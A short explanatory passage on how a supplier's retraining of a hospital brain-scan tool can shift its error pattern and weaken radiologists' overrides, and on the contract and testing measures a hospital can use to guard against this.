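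An update can make an override less effective even when the right to use it stays the same. Suppose the supplier of the brain-scan tool retrains it to miss fewer bleeds in older patients, but the new version misses more in children. The radiologist sees the same screen and can still reject a result. But after a year with the old version, the radiologist has learned to double-check the older patients, and nobody has said that the pattern of errors has changed. The hospital can protect itself by requiring notice of each change, testing the new version on its own scans and keeping the right to return to the old one. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital needs the supplier's agreement to return to the old version, because it has no copy of its own.
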